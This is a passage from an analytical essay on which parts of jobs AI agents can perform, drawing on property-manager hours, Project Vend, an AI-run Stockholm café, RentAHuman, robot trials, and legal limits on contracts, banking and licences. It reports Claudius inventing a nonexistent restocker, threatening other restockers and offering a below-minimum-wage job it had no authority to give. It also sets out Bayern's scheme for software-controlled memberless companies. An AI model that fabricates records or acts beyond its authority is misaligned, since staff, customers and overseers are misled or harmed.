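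An agent can make up some of the difference by reading. The retailer's 174,014 review comments average 16 words each, or about 2.8 million words in total. No new employee would read that much, but an agent with access could. Outside engineers who rated a sample judged that 51% of the comments explained the reasoning behind a suggestion, so much of the record would be useful. None of these studies tested whether reading such a record can replace the conversations around it.

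The written record also depends on people meeting in person. When engineers at the retailer talked less face to face, they wrote fewer comments and asked fewer follow-up questions. At Microsoft, the number of messages grew while contact between groups shrank. An agent whose human colleagues rarely see one another may have plenty to read and still lack the explanation it needs.

Other losses and errands apply only to people. Brucks and Levav found that people on video calls spend more time looking at their partner and less time looking around the room, and that people who looked around had more ideas. This is no reason to expect fewer ideas from an AI. An agent also doesn't need to collect a laptop, be photographed for a building pass or take a course on sitting properly. The time a remote worker spends on these errands should not count as work an agent fails to do.

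Meetings are less clear-cut. An agent can read a transcript instead of attending. But if a team moves its meetings online so that the agent can take part, the human members may help one another less, as teammates did at the retailer when one colleague sat elsewhere.

The studies do not give a percentage to subtract, because a drop in comments or disruptive papers cannot be converted into a share of working hours, and none of the people studied were replaced by software. A better method is to count the hours in an occupation's week that depend on someone being on site.

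### A property manager's week

Property managers are a useful example because they work partly at a desk and partly in the buildings they manage. Across real estate, rental and leasing, 16.0% of workers teleworked for all their hours in June 2026, 21.0% for some and 62.9% for none, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *52.5 percent of workers in financial activities teleworked in June 2026* (2026). The manager in this example teleworks for some hours, and all the hours given for the manager are illustrative.

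| Day | Activity | Hours | Does somebody have to be there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, at home | Rent accounts and reminders to late payers | 4 | No |
| | Tenants' emails and calls | 3 | No |
| | Handling a reported leak | 1 | Yes, the caretaker |
| Tuesday, at the buildings | Inspecting vacated flats | 4 | Yes |
| | Showing flats to applicants | 2.5 | Yes |
| | Letting in a plumber and checking the repair | 1.5 | Yes |
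| Wednesday, at home | Drafting leases and notices | 3 | No |
| | Budgets | 3 | No |
| | Comparing roofers' quotes with the caretaker's photographs | 2 | Yes, the caretaker |
| Thursday, at the office | Insurance claims and accounts | 4 | No |
| | Staff meeting | 1.5 | No |
| | Meeting a building's owner | 1.5 | Only if the owner insists |
| | Opening post and handing out keys | 1 | Yes |
| Friday, one visit and then home | Walking through a building with a city inspector | 2 | Yes |
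| | Reports to owners | 6 | No |

The manager works at home for 22 of the 40 hours, or 55%. This understates the digital work, because the claims, accounts and staff meeting on Thursday take 5.5 hours in the office but don't require anyone to be there. The manager personally has to be on site for 11 hours: all of Tuesday, the post and keys, and the inspector's visit.

Whether an agent could do another 4.5 hours of the work depends on other people. The manager can handle the leak and the quotes in three hours of phoning and reading only because a caretaker looks at the pipe and photographs the roof. If the caretaker would do the same for an agent, those three hours need no deduction. The caretaker's own time belongs to a different job and should not come out of the manager's 40 hours. A video call or a written report could replace the meeting with the owner, if the owner accepts it.

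Suppose that the starting figure comes from task labels that mark the inspections, viewings and plumber's visit as physical. That removes eight hours and leaves a digital share, D, of 32 ÷ 40 = 80%. The labels might still miss the visit with the inspector, if it falls under a task about complying with regulations that sounds like paperwork, as well as the post and keys, which are too minor to have a task of their own. Then:

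share left after the deduction = D − (m + r × c) ÷ H

Here m is the number of in-person hours the labels missed (3), c is the number of conditional hours (4.5), H is total hours (40), and r is the fraction of the conditional hours the agent loses because people will not help it or deal with it. The result is 72.5% if everyone cooperates (r = 0), about 67% if r is one half, and about 61% if nobody cooperates (r = 1).

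The 80% already excludes Tuesday, so subtracting all 11 in-person hours from it would remove Tuesday twice. Subtracting all 11 is correct only if the starting figure is a share of jobs that counts the manager's job as wholly teleworkable.

These results cover only what the agent can do without sending anyone to the buildings. Paying somebody to inspect the flats could add hours back. The hours spent signing leases may also need to be subtracted, because only a legal person can sign a lease.

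The value of r is the hardest to find. A company could estimate it by having an agent send the caretaker routine requests for a month and counting how many get done. The hours are easier to collect, but a single week is too short a record. An eight-hour fire-safety inspection once a year averages nine minutes a week, but a manager's diary of one ordinary week would probably not include it.

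## Adding physical work done through hired people and machines

An agent with a budget can pay somebody to inspect a flat. It can also book a plumber online and, if the building has electronic locks, let the plumber in. This is the usual reply to the objection that AI has no body, and it means that some of the hours subtracted for physical work can be added back to the estimate.

People who work from home can hire help too. Teleworkability figures ignore this, because they describe what workers can do at home themselves.

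### From an instruction to a finished job

Suppose an agent keeping a company's books needs someone to count the stock in a warehouse in another city. It has to write the instructions, find a person, pay them and check the count.

Instructions fail when the agent is wrong about the place. If the top shelves are visible only from a ladder, an agent that has never seen the warehouse may not mention the ladder, and a stranger hired for an hour, unlike someone who works there, may not know to count above eye level.

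Finding someone to hire is easy for unskilled tasks but hard when the task needs a licensed electrician the next morning. Whoever controls access to the site must also agree to let that person in.

Payment goes through the principal's account, and the principal may want to approve every purchase. For a longer engagement, the principal or another company also has to be the employer, because an agent is not a legal person.

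Checking is often the hardest step to do from a distance. The agent sees only what comes back through the network, such as a number, a form, or a photograph that may show the wrong shelf or have been taken last month. It can pay extra for a second person to recount a few aisles. Checking costs little when the work leaves a record that the worker does not control, such as the sales on a shop's till.

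Small failure rates compound across steps. If each of the four steps has an independent 90% chance of success, the whole job succeeds about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The agent can try again, but the hours people spent on the failed attempt are lost.

### Project Vend: a shop whose helpers were already there

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, let one of them run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for paying. Its partner was Andon Labs, a start-up that gives AI agents businesses to run and studies what happens. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Anthropic reported that Claudius could also email Andon Labs for physical help, and that the start-up's employees came by periodically to restock. Claudius therefore never had to find a worker or agree on a wage. Andon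 Labs also acted as the wholesaler, though Claudius was not told this.

The shop lost money, most of all on metal cubes that Claudius sold for less than it had paid. Most of Claudius's mistakes were commercial, but one episode concerned the physical work. Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for other restockers. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not fully explain the episode. If an agent relies on people to restock a shelf and its records wrongly show that somebody has agreed to do it, the shelf stays empty.

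The second phase used newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025).

The physical side changed much less. People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and Claudius still had no way to pay for purchases, so it needed a human for each one. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to recruit that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. This was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to employ anyone.

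Some of the metal cubes became profitable, which was much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave them itself.

### Andon Market: workers recruited by an agent

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a full-size shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. The start-up's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed the lease, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. The lease runs for three years, according to a company statement quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*.

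Luna recruited two full-time workers to run the shop floor. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. In its announcement, the company promised that, at least for now, "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". The trial shows that an agent can attract and choose staff when a company guarantees their pay, but not whether anybody would take the job without that guarantee.

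Having staff did not make the shop a success. The news site SFGate sent a reporter in September 2026, and the headline reproduced in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a shop with no customers and nothing useful for sale that was losing money fast. One visit is weak evidence about a shop's finances, but the complaints are about the choice of stock and the lack of demand, which more staff would not fix.

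### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs also leased a café in Stockholm and handed it to an agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini model. The café's website names Vectorview AB, a Swedish limited company, as the operating company, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*. Mona cannot be the baristas' legal employer, so that is presumably Vectorview or Andon Labs.

Much of the work of opening a café was digital. Mona read the lease and listed urgent tasks, including registering the food business and paying a $13,000 deposit on time. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Mona advertised on LinkedIn and Indeed within days and later hired two baristas, whom it manages over Slack. The advertisement's first line stated that an AI was hiring. About 30 people applied, some with doctorates. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI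 Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* reports that Mona passed over the applicants with doctorates and interviewed a man who had made coffee for four years.

Mona also obtained a permit for outdoor seating. Many Swedish online services require BankID, an electronic ID that proves who is applying, but the police service for these permits did not. If it had, Mona would have needed a person to apply. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), drawing on Andon Labs' own report, recounts that Mona submitted a sketch of a street it had never seen, and that the police sent the application back for revision. The revised application succeeded.

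Willison objects that trials like this one take up the time of people who never agreed to take part. These people included the police officer who reviewed the sketch and the suppliers who received emails headed "EMERGENCY" when Mona needed to cancel an order. The café's accounts don't include this time, but it is part of what an agent needs to act at a distance.

#### Orders for a kitchen it could not see

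In the first week Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid spoilage, it bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the strangest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves, on a shelf where customers could see them.

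Other mistakes concerned time and access. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. Mona also scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes, and it booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff.

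Some of this was a memory problem. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said she suspected the cause was Mona's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Once an old order fell outside it, she said, Mona no longer had any record of the purchase. Better record-keeping could fix that, but Mona still would not know that there was no stove unless somebody first wrote that down or photographed it.

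In the reported incidents, the baristas made the coffee and also corrected their manager, the AI agent Mona. One pointed out that sandwiches made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, and Mona agreed to stop. Mona could get physical work done by hiring the baristas, but it also depended on their knowledge of what was happening on site, which no job advertisement had asked for.

#### Sales and costs

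| Period | Result |
|---|---|
| First two weeks | 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in sales |
| Mid-April to mid-May 2026 | Over $5,700 in sales; over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget spent |
| From 15 March, under three months | 18,486 kronor left of 300,000 |
| November 2026 | Fewer than 10 purchases on most days |

The sources disagree about the starting budget. PBS's *The barista is human* and Landymore, both using Associated Press reporting, put it at $21,000, while Nextgov/FCW reported 300,000 kronor, or about $28,000, from a screen in the café. By either figure, most of the money was gone within three months, although some of it had paid for setting up the café.

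Two unusual deals helped early on. A customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months. If the first fortnight's sales include both payments, the two deals made up more than a quarter of the total.

Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the cost of running the model matched or exceeded revenue on many days. By the summer Andon Labs had already switched Mona from Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two managed the business. With fewer than ten purchases a day, a human manager's salary would also have exceeded the revenue, so the high cost relative to revenue reflects the lack of customers as much as the price of AI.

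Petersson, the start-up's co-founder, is more optimistic. At a *Fortune* conference in June 2026, he told the magazine that he doubted humans could run a vending machine much better than AI, and that the Swedish café had passed a labour inspection, as Lichtenberg reports. He conceded that the café and the shop are messier because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators. This fits the pattern across the trials. A vending machine needs the same few movements every week, while a café needs dozens of different ones, made by someone who knows what is in the fridge.

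### RentAHuman: who hires and who applies

Andon Labs supported each of these businesses as tenant, employer or helper of last resort. RentAHuman, an online marketplace that attracted press attention in 2026, promised to be more open by letting any AI agent post a task and hire a stranger to do it.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings in February 2026. The listings had drawn 50,953 applications in total, and half of them had 29 or more applications each. The median pay was $25 per worker.

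Of the same 303 listings, requesters posted 204 through the ordinary website, 52 with an API key, which lets a program post directly, and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. About a third therefore came through channels made for software, but autonomous agents did not necessarily post them, because a person can write a program that posts a listing or tell a chatbot to do it.

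More listings were available to study by the end of May. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, gathered 981 from RentAHuman and a smaller rival, then removed advertisements, offers of services and posts with no task. Of the remaining 779, 378 (48.5%) were requests for action in the physical world. So about half the tasks in a market known for giving AI a body did not require physical action.

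Only 72 of the 779 listings carried a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and they came from 20 displayed names. Another 676 carried a human label. The labels come from users or the platform and are unverified, but they suggest that people mostly hired other people. The rival site, Human Pages, had one listing in May and none open in August, and a third site, GoHireHumans, went from none to four.

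Of the 779 listings, 404 already had the status "cancelled" when YeckehZaare collected them. YeckehZaare did not observe whether anybody did the work, did it well or received the money. The study therefore supports the claim that an agent can find applicants, but it does not show how often the work is then done well and paid for.

It does show how requesters try to check work from a distance. They asked for photographs in 37.1% of listings, video in 26.6% and proof of location in 10.7%. Listings labelled as coming from an agent or bot called for physical action more often than those labelled human (75.0% against 44.7%), as well as photographs (56.9% against 35.1%), but rarely for proof of location (2.8%). A photograph of a full shelf is weak evidence if the requester cannot tell which shop it shows. The agent or bot listings came from only 20 names, and two-fifths of the listings were for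 research fieldwork, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

Nearly a third of the listings asked for proof of identity. This makes cheating harder, but it also requires workers to give personal details to a requester that may be software. Some people will refuse or want more money.

### Project Fetch: operating a machine

If the agent can operate a machine, the machine can replace both the person's hours and the supervisor's. Anthropic tested this with a four-legged robot and a beach ball.

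In August 2025 Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none with much experience of robots, into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Each team had a day to get a robot to fetch a ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with the team's own control program, and finally autonomously. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six, according to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

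Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team had not managed this by lunch, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. By evening the Claude team's robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but not bring it back. Two teams on one day are a very small sample. The participants also used Claude daily in their jobs, so losing it may have slowed the other team more than it would slow other people.

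The Claude team once told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds. The other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off. Like Mona's order for eggs, the command was valid and failed only because of what was in the room.

During the preparations, Anthropic had tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, the model in use that August, could do the tasks alone. It could not even connect to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that less than a year later a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, repeated most of the programming tasks without a team.

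| Who | Four tasks that both teams had finished | Five tasks, including one that only the Claude team had finished |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Not finished |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 min 35 s | 12 min 7 s (average of three trials) |

A researcher still plugged the laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction, approved commands and let the model move on to each new task. Nobody asked the model to use the hand-held controller.

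The large speed-up applies to the digital part of the work: reading data from a camera and a laser sensor, writing a control program and detecting the ball in an image. When the robot had to nudge the ball home by itself, the model could position it behind the ball but controlled the push badly, and the ball did not come back. People steering by hand had learned to control the push by watching the ball drift and correcting their next push. A researcher with more robotics experience did program autonomous fetching, and Ilie and colleagues think current models very likely could too, given more time and better supporting software.

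For an estimate of reach, the result means that an agent can quickly take over a machine that accepts commands from a computer and that somebody has already connected. Many machines do not accept such commands. "There's no API for a coffee maker", Petersson joked at the *Fortune* conference, meaning that no software interface lets an agent operate one. A task that looks suitable for machines may therefore still require somebody to buy and install a new one.

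### AI-directed human labour

The quickest way for AI to increase physical output may be to direct people, because they are more plentiful than robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made this argument in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. They expected AI to transform physical production in stages, first by directing human labour and later through factories run by robots. They thought the first stage alone could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.

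The idea is plausible because most physical jobs require knowledge as well as hands. A novice with a phone camera and an earpiece could repair a boiler if an expert watched and explained each step. There are too few human experts to accompany every novice, but an AI could be copied enough times to do it. Companies would not have to wait for better robots, since people already have the dexterity that Claude's robot lacked.

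Better instructions can shorten only the part of a job that isn't physical work. If a repair takes three hours, two to find the fault and one to replace the part, perfect instructions could at best cut it to one hour and so triple output. In general, if physical work takes a fraction *p* of the time, better instructions can multiply output per hour by at most 1 ÷ *p*. A tenfold gain requires *p* to be 10% or less, which may be true of some specialised repairs but not of cleaning floors or carrying boxes.

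Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could also move into physical work. But even if this doubled the hours of physical work available, each hour would have to produce five times as much to raise output tenfold. Better tools and reorganising the work could help, just as electric street lights meant that lamplighters no longer had to climb up to each lamp. Designing such changes is digital work, but building and installing them itself takes physical work, which may limit growth across the whole economy.

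The café is a small, early test of the argument and does not support it well. Davidson and Hadshar's first stage requires the AI to supply expertise to the worker, but in Stockholm much of the expertise came from the baristas, who knew about the kitchen when Mona did not. A camera and a better model might reverse that, but workers may not welcome constant direction. One barista told Nextgov/FCW that Mona had given the staff more freedom before Andon Labs changed the model, and that it now checked stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns.

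### Directing work is not replacing it

An agent can get a flat inspected by paying somebody, but that person still spends an afternoon on it. An estimate therefore needs to give both the share of work the agent can get done and the share of human hours it replaces.

The property manager's 40-hour week shows the difference. If the caretaker and the building's owner cooperate, the agent can do 29 hours of the work by itself. Someone has to be on site for the other 11, which can be divided up as follows, again with illustrative numbers:

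| How the work gets done | Hours of the manager's week | Does a person still spend the time? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, through a computer | 29 | No |
| An electronic lock, which lets the plumber in | 1 | No |
| A hired helper: inspections, viewings, checking the repair, post and keys | 8 | Yes |
| The manager, because the city inspector insists | 2 | Yes |

The helper also needs time that the manager did not, for travelling to unfamiliar buildings and reading instructions. Suppose this comes to two hours. Then:

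- reach = (A + M + P) ÷ H = (29 + 1 + 8) ÷ 40 = 95%
- human hours replaced = (A + M − X) ÷ H = (29 + 1 − 2) ÷ 40 = 70%

A is the hours of work the agent does alone, M the hours that machines take over, P the hours that hired people take over, X the extra human time that hiring causes, and H the total. Without the helper or the lock, the agent's reach and the share of human hours replaced would both have been 72.5%. The lock alone would have raised both to 75%. Hiring the helper then raised the agent's reach by 20 points but lowered the share of human hours replaced by 5 points. If a fifth of the helper's work has to be done twice, X rises by 1.6 hours and the share of human hours replaced falls to 66%.

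The 95% figure is useful to a property company that wants to know whether it still needs a manager. The 70% figure is a better measure of how much labour becomes free for other work, because the 95% counts the helper's eight hours as saved even though the helper still works them.

Reach also needs a limit, because an agent with enough money could in principle pay people to do anything. Without a limit, even surgery would count, since a hospital's software could hire a surgeon, and every occupation would score 100%. A sensible rule is to count a physical task only if people already sell it by the job to customers who are not present, and if the customer can check the result remotely. This rule includes viewings and simple inspections but excludes a night shift on a hospital ward, which needs staff whom the hospital knows, supervises and can call back during the night.

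## Subtracting what requires a legal person: contracts, accounts and licences

A property manager who works from home signs a contract with the building's owner, proves their identity and provides a bank account for their pay. In many US states, the manager or their employer also needs a real-estate broker's licence. Only a legal person can meet these requirements, and task labels are based on the assumption that the worker can meet them.

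Legal identity also gives people a reason to trust a stranger. A property owner can let a manager they have never met collect the rent because, if the manager keeps it, the owner can sue, the state can withdraw the manager's licence and a court can impose a prison sentence. An AI has no money of its own to lose and nobody can imprison it, so somebody else has to be liable for what it does.

### Contracts made by software

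In the United States, software can already make a contract that binds the company using it. Under the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, enacted in 2000, a court may not reject a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Every state except New York has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Massachusetts version, *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if no human knew about it or read the terms.

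These laws were a response to online shops and to factories whose computers reorder parts, and they treat the software as a tool. The uniform act defines a transaction as occurring between persons, who include individuals, companies and government agencies but not software. If an accounting firm's software agent buys a subscription, the contract is between the firm and the seller. If the agent acts for nobody, the seller has no one to enforce the deal against.

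UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, has written a model law on the same principle. The UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) without a vote, but a model law has no force until a country enacts it. Under this one, the parties can agree in advance whose act an automated message is. If they have not, the act belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if that person did not know about the particular act. UNCITRAL's official guide lists facts that help to identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

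The act still belongs to that person when the result is unexpected. If the accounting firm's agent orders 10,000 printer cartridges for an office with two printers, the firm has placed an order. But under an optional article of the model law, the supplier may not rely on the order if the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it. A supplier that normally sells the firm four cartridges a year would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to know. The Stockholm café's order of 6,000 napkins would be less clear, because a café might want that many.

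Businesses can settle such questions in their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard clauses drafted with UNCITRAL, although the European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 version.

Companies have also been held liable for what their software tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

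Liability is harder to assign when several parties share control. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary on RentAHuman, asks whether a worker's contract there is with the agent's developer, the account owner or the platform. Criminal law adds a difficulty because guilt usually depends on what someone intended or knew, and a person who gives an agent a broad goal may never see the unlawful instruction it sends to a worker. In *The Shadow Boss*, Lee (2026) fears that the worker would then take the blame as the last human in the chain, but bases this argument on invented scenarios, not court cases.

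A valid contract also needs the other party's agreement. The federal act does not require any private party to accept electronic records, and a contract can require a human to take part. The building's owner can therefore insist that a person sign, however capable the agent is.

### State laws against AI personhood

Some US states have passed laws to prevent AI from becoming a legal person. Idaho was first, in 2022, and Utah followed in 2024. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reports that the Idaho bill's sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, land, weather or plants. The code defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of persons who are not individuals, so an AI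 cannot have the status of a company either.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted laws excluding AI from personhood. It lists North Dakota among the states with a law, but Liebman points out that legislators there removed that exclusion before passing the bill and left only a general definition of "person". Tennessee's governor signed a bill excluding AI from personhood in spring 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2.

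Many of the sponsors are worried about liability. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI. In September 2026, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel proposed a bill that would also prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

These laws hardly change what an agent can do today. AI was not a legal person in these states before, and an agent that makes contracts for a company does not need to be one. The laws matter more for the future. On the dominant theory, which Liebman describes, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, and corporations, ships and cities already qualify. A legislature could add AI, but Idaho and Utah have ruled that out unless they repeal their statutes.

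### Bayern's company without members

A company is already a legal person, so an AI that controlled one might not need personhood of its own. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a similar case in 1986. In his story, as retold by JURIST, a corporation replaces its workers with machines, lets computers make its decisions and buys back all its own shares, and outsiders hardly notice.

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, developed a legal arrangement that puts software in control of a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners are called members, and a contract called the operating agreement sets out how the company makes decisions. Somebody founds an LLC, writes into the agreement that the company will act as a piece of software directs, and then leaves it without members. The company can still own property and make contracts,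 and the software determines the company's actions. Häusermann, in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, a reply from the standpoint of Swiss law, describes the result as de facto legal personhood.

One objection is that the law may dissolve a company with no members. In a variant of the scheme, two LLCs own each other, so each has a member but no human belongs to either. Others object that judges would find some way to stop it. Bayern (2019) replies to them in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, and in a shorter version of the argument asks how a company with no members differs from one with thousands who may act only unanimously. Other states usually respect the internal rules of the place where a company was formed, so a single permissive jurisdiction might be enough.

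The new state laws may not cover this arrangement. Utah's ban applies to AI, but in Bayern's scheme the legal person is the LLC. Ohio's House Bill 469, still pending in June 2026, would address it more directly. The bill would ban appointing an AI to a management role in a corporation or other organisation, according to LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025).

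Even if courts accepted the scheme, the company would soon need people. In US federal courts, a company can appear only through a licensed lawyer. Opening a bank account also requires a human.

### Bank accounts, payment schemes and wallets

A US bank has to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account. For an individual, this means collecting a name, date of birth, address and identification number. For most private companies, the bank must also identify each human who owns a quarter or more of the company and one human with significant responsibility for running it. A company without members has no owners to report, but the bank still has to identify a human who runs it. Bayern's scheme could therefore produce a legal person that can't open an ordinary bank account unless a human accepts that role.

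An agent with a principal avoids the problem because the account belongs to the principal. The difficulty is giving the agent enough access to buy things without letting it empty the account. Payment companies began to offer ways of doing this in 2025. With Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs a digital mandate that sets out what the agent may buy, and the merchant and the bank can check a purchase against it. Visa and Mastercard have schemes that identify the agent to the shop and replace the card number with a restricted substitute. Such schemes could remove one limit on Claudius, Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, which needed a human for every purchase, though a person or company with an account would still pay the bill.

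Governments may also issue identification to AI agents. Estonia plans to give them digital identification numbers so that it can limit and audit what they do on people's behalf (Alger, 2026, *Estonia to Grant Digital IDs to AI Agents*). Such a number would show which agent acted and with whose permission, but it would not make the agent eligible to be a bank customer in its own right.

Cryptocurrency is different because it doesn't involve a bank. Whoever holds a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend what is in the wallet, and software can hold a key as easily as a person can. Bayern concluded in 2014 that Bitcoin let software do business on its own behalf, without its finances being tied to any human or company. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has since launched x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web service as part of requesting it.

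But controlling a wallet is weaker than owning the coins in it. If somebody takes them, the agent cannot sue to get them back. Most landlords, employees and tax offices also want ordinary money, and the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency generally have to check their customers' identities.

RentAHuman shows how quickly such a business ends up relying on banks. In February 2026, Lee described it as a site where agents paid workers in cryptocurrency and nobody checked identities. By July, according to JURIST, payments went through ordinary cards and bank transfers. JURIST's commentator, a lawyer in Iran, tried to register as a worker and learned that paid tasks were not available there, so even a human with a legal identity may be unable to get paid.

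### Licences and sign-off

Some digital work needs a licensed human even if software can do it perfectly. A lawyer has to sign a client's filings in a US federal court. An engineer has to seal the plans for many kinds of building. The federal act on electronic signatures allows notaries to work electronically, but the person authorised to notarise must still sign.

The share of workers who hold a licence is a poor guide to how much digital work licensing affects. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at a little over a fifth of employed Americans, but that includes nurses, electricians and hairdressers, whose work is mostly physical. Much of the desk work that licensed people do also doesn't require anyone's signature.

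Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga rated 40.2% of labour time as open to AI and almost another fifth as restricted by professional standards or regulation, which allows a closer estimate of how much digital work needs a licensed signature. If all of that fifth were digital, it would make up about a third of the combined total (20 ÷ 60). This estimate is probably too high, because a professional standard can restrict how people do a task without requiring anyone to sign it.

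A signature also takes less time than the work it approves. If an agent drafts a document that used to take an engineer ten hours, and the engineer checks it in one, a person still spends a tenth of the original time. In general:

share of digital hours that people still spend on sign-off = L × v

L is the share of digital hours spent on work that needs a licensed person's approval, and v is the time the approval takes as a fraction of the time the work used to take. If L is one third, approvals take about 3% of the original digital hours when v is a tenth and about 17% when v is one half. The 40.2% figure leaves out all tasks that need approval, so it is too low for an agent whose principal employs somebody who can sign.

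The value of v depends on how much the signer trusts the agent. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A lawyer who knows of that case has good reason to look up every citation. Engineers are often not allowed to seal plans unless they supervised the work, so an engineer has to spend more time on a project than it takes to glance at the finished drawings.

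States can also change who needs a licence, and they are moving in different directions. In January 2026 Utah, which refuses to recognise AI as a person, began a pilot in which an AI system renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Tennessee has prohibited AI from representing itself as a mental health professional, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). A state can therefore allow an AI to do licensed work without making it a legal person, or refuse to allow it however good the AI is.

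### Websites that block agents

A property manager can log in to an insurer's website without raising suspicion, but the site may block an AI agent for being software, even if it uses the same password.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has made this kind of blocking easier. Since July 2026, its customers can set separate rules for three kinds of AI traffic, as Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) explains. "Search" covers programs that index pages, "Training" covers those that collect text to train models, and "Agent" covers those that act for a person in real time. Since 15 September, Cloudflare has blocked agents by default on pages with advertisements, according to ITdaily's *Cloudflare introduces new rules for managing AI bots*.

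The default probably affects research more than administration, because news and price-comparison sites carry advertisements, while an insurer's claims form usually does not. Cloudflare also lets websites make exceptions by setting a separate rule for each of the most common personal agents. Many website owners want to let in agents that order food or book trips, according to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, which introduces a cryptographic way of recognising agents.

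A lawsuit may decide how much control a website has over AI agents that use its customers' accounts. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop from a user's Amazon account. Amazon argued that the agent has to identify itself and that Amazon may refuse it. Perplexity replied that the agent works for the user and should have the same permissions as the user. In March 2026 a federal judge provisionally sided with Amazon, finding that Comet had permission from its users to enter their accounts but did not have permission from Amazon. An appeals court then paused the judge's order.

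An agent can use any site where its principal has an account, if the principal's permission is enough. If the site's permission is also necessary, each company can decide whether to admit the agent, and some have a commercial reason to refuse. For example, a shop that earns money from advertisements earns less from them when software does the browsing. The principal's own systems are unaffected, so the deduction is largest for jobs that involve a lot of buying, booking or searching on other companies' sites.

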